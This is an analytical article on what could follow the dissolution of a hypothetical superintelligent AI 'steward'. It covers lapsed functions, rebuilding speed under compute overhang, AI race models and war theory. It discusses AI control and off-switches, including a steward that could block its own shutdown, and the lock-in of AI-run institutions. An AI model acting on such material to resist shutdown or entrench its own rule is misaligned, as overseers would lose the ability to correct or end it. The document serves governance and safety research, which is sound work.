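# Power vacuum and renewed AI races after a superintelligent steward is dissolved

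## What a steward does and what ends when it is switched off

A steward is a superintelligent AI that governs some or all world affairs for humanity's benefit and stops anyone from building a rival. "Superintelligent" means far more capable than the best humans at almost any intellectual task. No steward exists, but people propose one because they expect many governments and companies to become able to build dangerous AI, and they doubt that treaties or police could hold all of them back for long. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, listed "sovereign AI" as one of four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of danger, along with international coordination, a project that draws its power from AI, and some other decisive technological lead.

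Some versions of the idea require that humans be able to switch the steward off later. If they do, they lose the machine that was holding back dangerous AI, while the reasons for building such AI may well remain. The steward's work then goes undone unless someone takes it over.

A steward is one kind of singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost invisible. All three would be able to solve global coordination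 problems, including dangerous arms races.

A steward with an off-switch fits this definition of a singleton awkwardly, since a singleton can prevent threats like a switch in human hands. Perhaps the steward could block the switch but doesn't, in which case the humans are relying on its goodwill. Or perhaps the singleton is the steward together with whoever holds the switch. Bostrom allows for this reading, because a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives may decide its goals. On this second reading, the world keeps a single top authority right after the shutdown, though a much weaker one, if the switch-holders can still act as one body. It loses that authority if they are a dozen governments that agreed only about the switch.

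### Ending a steward, as opposed to fixing it

Dissolution means ending the steward's authority and its operation. Humans unhappy with a steward have milder options. They can correct it by repairing a fault or changing its goals while it stays in office. They can narrow its powers, for instance by taking economic policy away and leaving it the ban on rival AI. They can also pause it and restart it a week later, or replace it with another AI that holds the same office. Under any of these options, anyone who wants to build a forbidden AI still faces a steward, either immediately or soon, whereas dissolution removes that obstacle. The line between pausing and dissolving is blurry, though, because governments that doubt the restart will start to act as if the steward were gone for good.

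*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early design by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes several of these options. It describes a system that would carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to work out, a young version of the system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. The choice among these makes little practical difference while programmers still watch over a young system, but it would matter a great deal once the system had governed for ten years.

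### Proposals for a temporary ruler

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) sets out the clearest plan for an AI that rules temporarily and then gives up power. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted time to prepare for the Singularity, the point at which machines far smarter than people transform the world in unpredictable ways. His argument for an "AI Nanny" has five premises. First, halting technological progress is impractical. Second, progress lets smaller and less capable groups do greater damage. Third, humans will become less and less able to watch for that damage and prevent it. Fourth, a limited guardian is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny must be temporary.

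The Nanny would stand about as far above humans as humans stand above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a very large force of robots, and connect to building systems, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
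- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers
- a duty to stop anyone from developing technologies that would get in the way of its other goals
- a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
- openness to thoughtful people who suspect that it has misread its goals

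Goertzel compares the system to a nanny, but under the third item it hands control to a more intelligent machine rather than back to humans. The ban on threatening technologies might prevent anyone from preparing that machine. Even the best-known plan for a temporary AI ruler therefore describes replacing the ruler, and doesn't cover the case in which humans switch it off and govern themselves.

Goertzel admits that the figure of 200 years is arbitrary. Of what should happen afterward, Goertzel writes, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point", because two centuries of protected research would leave people much better placed to decide. If the hard problems were still unsolved, humanity could launch the Nanny again, possibly with a better condition for ceding control. If someone solved them after 20 years, everyone would still have to wait the remaining 180. Goertzel's whole reply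 to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after launch is "Oops", since the design has no emergency shutdown and the mistake could not be undone.

A further difficulty, which Goertzel does not address, is that his premises about technology would still apply when the Nanny's rule ends. If small groups can do enormous damage in year one of that rule, they can presumably do more in year 200, unless something else has changed. Goertzel also suspects that a world without governments would fall to gangs of armed thugs, and puts the need for a Nanny in the same broad category as the need for government. The article predicts that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity rather than an example to follow. These arguments for installing a guardian are also reasons to worry about switching it off.

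Later accounts leave open how long the steward would serve. The abstract of Goertzel's journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that delays the Singularity until humanity understands it better, or one that forestalls it forever. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, add a third possibility, a delay that ends when certain conditions are met. They also record an objection from the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If they are right, the builders of a working steward would already know a good deal about building safe AI, which is somewhat reassuring about the aftermath. But the people who race after a dissolution may not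 be those builders, and may not take the trouble to make their AI safe.

Yudkowsky's plan has a more flexible ending. The initial system is a first draft, whose main job is to work out what humanity would rather have. It could rewrite itself or be replaced by something else, such as another superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution. If people's considered wishes were against having such a system, it would undergo "an orderly shutdown". Yudkowsky also expected a gradual move to direct voting as people became wise enough for their votes to match their deeper wishes. Nobody has to plan the aftermath, because the system predicts outcomes that people would later regret and changes course to avoid them. A steward that could do this would not shut down if destructive conflict was about to follow, at least if people would predictably regret it. But the plan then depends on the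 forecasting, and Yudkowsky warned in the same document that the technical problems might prove impossible and that the whole approach might soon be abandoned.

Some writers think a steward might never end. Bostrom remarks that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off every internal challenge. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could faithfully pursue a fixed set of values until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves called for stopping. With the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, such an institution could last for millions of years. The paper argues that this is feasible but says little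 about how likely it is. It also argues that an institution can store copies of its values in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase them all. A well-built steward would therefore seldom disappear by accident. Someone would have to decide to end it, and those who want that option probably need to build it in at the start.

Some people who favour strict controls now still want them to end eventually. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a ban on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, but says the monitoring that enforces it should not be permanent. It argues that keeping humanity at its present level forever would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and would be a poor choice even if it didn't.

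Very little has been written about what happens after a steward is switched off. The nearest recent work is Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper that surveys proposals and existing treaties for the conditions under which states might relax or leave an agreement to limit AI. When such an agreement ends, the governments that made it are still governing, whereas switching off a steward removes the governing authority itself. Researchers therefore have to draw on studies of AI pauses and arms races, or on the history of treaties, rulers and states that came to an end, and judge in each case how much applies to a steward.

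### Four functions that lapse

In a hypothetical case, a steward has banned the training of frontier AI for ten years, but not chips or data centres. Over that decade, the world's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) has grown a hundredfold. Two large states each hold 30 percent of it, and ten smaller states share the remaining 40 percent. Humans then switch off the steward, which had also been running the power grids and the network that monitors for forbidden training.

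On these figures, each large state owns thirty times as much compute as the whole world had when the ban began, and the average small state owns four times as much as the world had then. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* likens compute built up during a pause to kindling stacked near a fire.

The first function to end is the suppression of rival AI. Finnveden and colleagues give an idea of what this involves. They write that a dominant institution would need enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up an institution of comparable strength, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. In the invented case, the ban on rival AI may remain law after the switch-off, but there is no longer any assurance that someone will notice a violation and be strong enough to stop it.

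Enforcement of agreements between states also ends. Two neighbours might have cut their armies because the steward guaranteed their border. They did not need their own inspectors or penalties to impose on each other, so they probably have neither. Even if their agreement worked perfectly for ten years, they may have no way to enforce it themselves.

Ordinary people would first notice the loss of essential services. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems may become as central to daily life as the internet, which also has no simple off-switch. Goertzel's Nanny would be that central from the outset because it would be linked to factories, vehicles and buildings. In the invented case, switching off the steward ends the ban on frontier AI but also removes the operator of the power grids. A population that depends on electricity may therefore be unable to use the off-switch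 without serious harm.

The fourth function is custody of dangerous knowledge and equipment. Goertzel does not list it as a separate goal, but it follows from the ban on threatening technologies. A steward that stops people from making engineered plagues or forbidden AI has to know what these look like. Over the years it would plausibly collect seized designs, sealed laboratories and records of who tried what. The most dangerous item may be the steward's own weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI. Someone will still hold all of this after the switch-off.

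A power vacuum, in which an authority has gone and nobody has yet taken over its functions, can be partial, because the steward's functions need not lapse together. Engineers might keep the grids running on simpler software while nobody watches the data centres. A successor institution is a body of humans, or of humans and limited AI systems, that takes over a function the steward performed. It might be ready for one job and years away from being ready for another.

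### Four ways it can end

The size of the power vacuum depends a good deal on how the stewardship ends. In a planned dissolution, people know the date or condition well ahead, as with Goertzel's 200 years, so they have time to train grid operators and set up inspectorates. States that intend to race also have time to prepare. The two large states in the invented case could each plan a training run to start on the day the ban loses its enforcer.

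When a steward is dissolved in an emergency because something is badly wrong with it, there may be no successor for any of its functions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that the time between recognising a dangerous AI and losing the chance to stop it could be precariously short. A safety switch is meant to act quickly, so it is used before anyone has arranged who will run services such as power stations.

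A dissolution is disputed when some humans want it and others resist it. They might disagree about whether the steward is faulty or who gains when it goes, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that people may one day liken switching off an AI to murder. Goertzel touches on the violence that could follow when discussing a different worry, that the Nanny's developers might hide an override in it. Others who suspected this would likely capture and torture the developers for the password. An off-switch gives people the same reason to target whoever controls it, whether they want to press it or make sure that nobody can. A planned dissolution can also become disputed late on if a state that agreed to the date decides that it would lose out.

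Finally, the steward may end its own rule, as Yudkowsky's design permits and as Finnveden and colleagues allow when an institution's values imply that it should stop. A steward that weighs the consequences first has presumably prepared for its departure, so this could be the least disruptive ending. Shutdown by a built-in trigger could be more disruptive. Yudkowsky's young system suspends itself or shuts down when human wishes become too chaotic to extrapolate, which is a sensible precaution for a machine that does not yet run anything. A mature steward with the same trigger would be most likely to leave when people disagreed most about what should happen next.

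## How fast dangerous AI could be rebuilt

Once the steward is gone, states that fear a rival AI have only as much time to act as it takes someone to build one. Rebuilding has two stages. First, a builder must get back to an AI that can do AI research on its own. Then that AI must improve its successors until one of them is dangerous to everyone. This second stage is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Nobody has observed either stage after a steward's dissolution, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from today's AI industry and on models of AI pauses.

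Saved models, known techniques and experienced people mostly shorten the first stretch, while compute mostly shortens the second. Chip factories determine how quickly a builder can get more compute. Compute that a ban kept from being used for frontier AI and known but unused techniques together form an overhang, which would let AI progress abnormally fast once the ban ended.

### What a builder would start with

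The quickest way to start rebuilding dangerous AI is to run an old model. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model and keep them. In October 2026, *Data Insights*, from the AI industry research group Epoch AI, put such models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for other skills, a ban that began now would leave copies of models about half a year behind the frontier on private disks all over the world. A steward would have to find nearly all of these copies to make builders start from scratch.

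A builder with no saved model has to train one, and better methods make that cheaper every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and fitted the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b rises as the methods improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain because k differs between the Llama families, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

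Someone reproducing a known capability may do better than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result rests mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good objection to 60-fold as a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less after a ban, because the last models trained before the steward took over could easily have been inefficient too.

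The price of using AI falls even faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for a fixed capability, but notes that these include cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Once the hardware gains are excluded, the decline due to better algorithms is close to the rate for training compute.

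The growth rate of compute is more certain. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold and says signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold.

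In the invented case, compute grows a hundredfold over ten years. At the present rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow that much in about five years and nearly ten-thousandfold in ten. But a ban on frontier AI would remove much of the reason to buy chips, so compute may grow more slowly during a decade under a steward.

A builder who needs more chips than they own has to wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. That estimate assumes working chip factories.

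### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson's July 2026 post for Forethought, the source of the kindling comparison, estimates how such growth would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. It examines "Plan A", a proposal from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Compute would rise by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year until early 2033, for a three-year total of 2.1 orders, or a little over a hundredfold. Another year at that rate and six at about 0.2 would add 1.9 orders by 2040, roughly another hundredfold.

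The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold rises, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would go 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold rises, the explosion would go 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600, and take about 14 hours.

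Plan A's early growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year is a fivefold annual increase, twice as fast as You's figure for chip sales. At You's rate, the first hundredfold increase would take five years instead of three. It would take three years at Li's rate for running agents, which may be the better comparison because an intelligence explosion depends on running large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that, soon after AI can do AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers could improve software without waiting for new chips.

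Davidson also counts algorithmic techniques as tinder. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would own enough compute for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion, so more of them would need to be monitored.

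How bad this is depends on what someone expected to happen without the deal. Davidson notes that a person who already thought extinction 99 percent likely has little to lose from a faster explosion. But someone else might have put the risk at 10 percent because they expected a shortage of compute to prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. In that case, the build-up of compute could cause the explosion they had ruled out.

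The 14-hour figure is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips will not produce it sooner. If compute cannot shorten 5 percent of the original year, about 18 days, and the rest speeds up as Davidson says, the explosion takes 32 days in 2033 instead of 15, and 19 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. The second hundredfold increase in compute then saves only 13 days. Another commenter argued that training models in new and difficult skills is currently one of these slow steps. Davidson's figure for 2033 is therefore much safer to use than the one for 2040, though neither is a forecast.

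### The sums for the invented case

The same arithmetic works for the invented case. Suppose that an explosion using all the world's compute when the ban began would have taken a year. A large state has 30 times that much compute, which is log₁₀(30) ≈ 1.48 tenfold increases, so its explosion goes 5^1.48 ≈ 11 times as fast and takes 34 days. An average small state has four times the starting amount, or about 0.6 tenfold increases, so its explosion takes about four and a half months.

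The fivefold figure is the weakest part of this because nobody can test it directly until an intelligence explosion happens. The table shows what happens if the figure is wrong.

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | All the world's compute (100 times) | One large state (30 times) | One small state (4 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute makes no difference) | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |
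| 2 | 91 days | 131 days | 240 days |
| 3.2 | 37 days | 67 days | 183 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 34 days | 138 days |
| 10 | 4 days | 12 days | 91 days |

A large state's explosion takes twelve days at a tenfold speed-up and over four months at a twofold one. Across that range, a small state that starts on the same day finishes about 80 to 120 days after the large one, so small states have good reason to fear large ones whichever estimate is right. The two large states are evenly matched, and a three-week head start for one of them would last for most of the contest at a fivefold speed-up but only a small part of it at a twofold one.

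The same numbers affect the response window, which is the time other parties have to act after they detect a forbidden project and before it becomes decisive. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether benchmark scores would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months, and raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the runs where nothing had changed. At the fivefold figure, a large state would have finished by then. Its rivals would need to detect the project through its compute use or through spies, well before it showed up in benchmark scores.

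### Resuming after a pause

Davidson treats the whole explosion as a single stage. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one laboratory through it, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast (the third row of the table). Research also speeds up as the laboratory's own models improve.

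If the laboratory stops for 12 months at the very start, its compute quadruples in that time. It then restarts at twice its original speed and crosses every later milestone faster than it would have without the pause. Gan's equations imply that it finishes a little over 23 months after the original start, so the year's pause delays the end by only about five months. If its compute had instead grown a hundredfold before the restart, as in the invented case, it would finish about three months after restarting.

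Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly risk of operating a model of a given capability, and it adds up with time. Step hazard is the risk of moving on to a stronger model, and Gan assumes that it depends on how far the laboratory moves and not on how fast. If safety research during the pause achieves nothing, the pause changes the total hazard by

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × [t₀′(F) − tₚ′(F)] dF

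In this formula, δ is the length of the pause in months, F\* is the capability at which the laboratory stops, and h(F) is the monthly state hazard at capability F. The terms t₀′ and tₚ′ are the time the laboratory spends per unit of capability without and with the pause. The integral runs from F\* to the end of the climb. The left-hand term is the exposure added during the pause. Gan subtracts the exposure avoided afterwards, when the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level.

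For a 12-month pause at the start, waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly harmless, and the faster climb removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe drops by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 70. A later pause leaves a more dangerous model running for a year. The added and removed hazard are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any pause that starts later raises the risk.

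So Gan finds that the rush after an early pause makes catastrophe less likely, which is nearly the opposite of Davidson's worry. They differ because of the assumption about step hazard. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, and identifies this as the overhang worry. Danger very likely would rise that way after a steward is dissolved. A state that goes through several generations of AI in a month has little time to test each one, and its rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, have little time to do anything except panic or copy it.

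A steward also changes the waiting term. If it keeps every dangerous model switched off, waiting adds almost no risk beyond whatever monthly risk the steward itself poses. People could also use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, each month of that research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a year leaves about 36 percent. Nobody has measured that rate, so Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgments, but it shows how much a decade of safety work might reduce the hazard if the results still apply to whatever people build afterwards.

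### Banning chips, software or both

The invented case is a software-only ban, like the pause in Plan A, which is the kind of ban that leaves the most compute behind. Such a ban may also make old techniques more valuable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a made-up example, one method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers might have shelved such a method before the ban because it helped too little, then find that it helps much more with a hundred times the compute.

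A hardware-only ban stops factories from making new AI chips but lets software research continue, so capability keeps rising. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone, with training compute fixed, would add about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, a recent frontier model built with limited hardware. Export controls had cut its Chinese developer off from many of the best chips, and the model's final training run took only 2.788 million chip-hours.

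A steward that let software research run freely would have more and more potential builders to watch. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If software efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to about 5 × 10²³ after three years. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a cluster too small for inspectors to notice might soon be enough. A reply pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

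Sixfold yearly progress probably would not last under such a ban, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Their model rules out an explosion from software alone. If they are right, a hardware ban would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware progress. The effect on algorithms would be much smaller if Davidson is right that scale-dependent methods are only a small drag.

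Davidson is unsure but leans towards holding hardware back first and letting software advance slowly. The main drawback is that extra compute is probably the safer way to gain capability. It lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, whereas smaller, more efficient ones may reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson's best argument for starting with a hardware pause is that it is easier to reverse. People can build more data centres if the pause turns out badly, but reversing a hardware build-up means destroying enormously valuable property. The argument is even stronger for a steward, which could order such destruction while in office, whereas the governments that come after it would probably have to fight each other to do the same.

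A ban on both new chips and new methods leaves the smallest overhang. Existing chips age, nobody stockpiles new methods, and anyone who resumes building AI starts roughly where the last builder stopped, with years of construction needed to get much further. But people go a decade without many useful things that better AI would have provided, and a hidden store of chips becomes more valuable because rivals have so few. For people who expect to switch their steward off one day, this is the only one of these bans under which a longer stewardship doesn't obviously make rebuilding after the shutdown faster and more dangerous.

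### Whether the skills would be lost

A long ban might even make rebuilding slower, because people forget how to do things they no longer do. The best-known version of this argument comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on the recollections of weapons designers and the history of how the bomb spread to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully put into words or diagrams. If the work stopped and the old designers taught no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft instead of just copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought even a testing ban might cause some of the knowledge to disappear.

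AI laboratories probably rely on tacit knowledge too, but they pass it on quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that their staff has grown roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared. At that rate, more than half of the staff at any time have been there less than a year. Newcomers evidently learn the work fast, but they do it beside colleagues who already know it. Those colleagues would be scarcer after a ten-year ban and gone after the 200 years that Goertzel proposed.

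Some of the know-how isn't tacit. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted information had been written down, so it will last as long as the archive that holds it.

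Saved models are a more serious problem for the uninvention argument. A weapons designer's judgment is lost when the designer retires, but an AI that has learned to plan and run experiments can be copied perfectly, and its skill lasts as long as one copy survives. Anyone who holds such a model after the steward goes, whether they kept it legally or stole it, immediately has the equivalent of a staff of experienced researchers. Even if the steward erased every frontier model, it might have allowed weaker AI for ordinary programming and science. That AI could help people relearn the rest by trial and error. This is far easier than with nuclear weapons, because a small training run is cheap and quick and, unlike a nuclear test, produces no seismic signal.

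Lost expertise is more likely to delay the rebuilding of chip factories than of AI software, because much of the skill in chipmaking lies in running delicate machinery, and nobody can restore a factory from a disk. If a hardware ban lasted long enough for the factories to close and their engineers to retire, it might delay a large build-up by years. Capable AI would shorten that delay by an unknown amount, since it could read every manual but would still have to wait for the equipment. Closing the factories would not slow a builder who already owned enough chips.

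Disuse would also erode skills the world would want to keep. People learn to test frontier models, and to notice when something is wrong with one, largely by working with them. After ten years without any, a state could bring back an old model in an afternoon but have hardly anyone who knew how to check it.

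## Why states might race again, and what happened when arms limits lapsed

A state that could build dangerous AI within weeks of the steward's shutdown might still choose not to, because racing is expensive and could kill even the winner's own citizens. Some game theorists argue that rivals would race anyway, while others argue that they could sensibly hold back. There are also three historical cases in which a set of arms limits ended while the countries it bound were still rivals. None of this evidence comes from a world that has lost a steward, and the countries in those treaties had always had to watch and deter one another.

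### A race in which haste causes disasters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It has four ingredients:

- Each team has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low μ means that recklessness does.
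- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is n.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others pick.

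If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. It would like to be more careful, but the runner-up would then gain by overtaking it. At a safety level of 0.8, for example, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At 0.6, the runner-up gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to reduce its safety.

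If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If the two are exactly equal, it reaches 100 percent. After a long ban, the lead could be very small. In the invented case, the two large states have equal compute, and neither has trained a frontier model for ten years. The ten small states hardly affect the risk while they stay well behind, because it depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up.

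In the model, disaster between equals is certain only because teams can keep matching each other's safety cuts without limit. A real laboratory would probably stop at some point, if only because its staff would refuse to continue. But it is plausible that the risk rises as rivals become more equal, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that near-equal rivals have less time to respond to a secret advance.

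Surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows even its own capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra chance of winning is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n, since the team would have won anyway one time in n. These balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, averaged over teams with random capabilities:

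| What each team knows | 2 teams | 12 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 83% |
| Only its own | 56% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 85% |

In 2013, AI developers were close to the top row, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A steward would permanently end that ignorance, because everyone would know that superintelligence can be built and many would have a fair idea of how. The steward's monitoring network might also leave a good record of how much compute each state owns. This knowledge makes a race between two contenders much more dangerous, but it makes almost no difference with twelve, because that race is already so dangerous.

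### The peace a weaker state would have to accept

The race model leaves out force, though a losing state could attack the winner's data centres. Such an attack would need explaining, because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why states fail to reach such a deal. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. An effective sheriff makes peace possible between them, as a steward does for the states it governs. Without a sheriff,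 neither gunslinger can believe the other's promise, and experience doesn't help because whoever trusts wrongly is killed.

Commitment problems also arise when one state expects to grow stronger. It may sincerely offer its rival generous terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is strong. As Fearon points out, the declining state fights now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

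Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Let d be the share of everything in dispute that a war would destroy, and let r be the rise in one state's chance of winning a war between now and the next round of bargaining. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when

r(1 − d) > d

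Suppose two states each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. One is building an AI that will raise its chance to 80 percent. If the other state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the original total from then on. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves 36 percent, so the other state fights now. The condition for war is also met, since the shift in the odds times the share that survives (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) is more than the share destroyed (0.2). Both states would do better with a permanent even split, which gives each 50 percent instead of 40, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep to it.

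If a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, any rise in power above 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. The threshold is d/(1 − d), where d is the share destroyed, so it climbs quickly as war becomes more destructive. It reaches 100 points when a war would destroy half of everything, so by this arithmetic no rise in power is large enough to make a full nuclear war worth starting.

For a small attack that causes 5 percent destruction, the threshold is only about 5 points. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that a state might risk a limited strike on a rival's chip factories and data centres, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay small. But Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. A strike on a data centre settles it only until the owner builds another, so the true threshold for such a strike must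 be higher than 5 points.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell compares the change in power during each round of bargaining with what the two sides save by not fighting. If the same 30-point rise took ten rounds, each round would bring only 3 points, and the states could adjust their deal each time. An intelligence explosion could compress the change into about a month, when diplomats could probably complete one round of serious bargaining at most.

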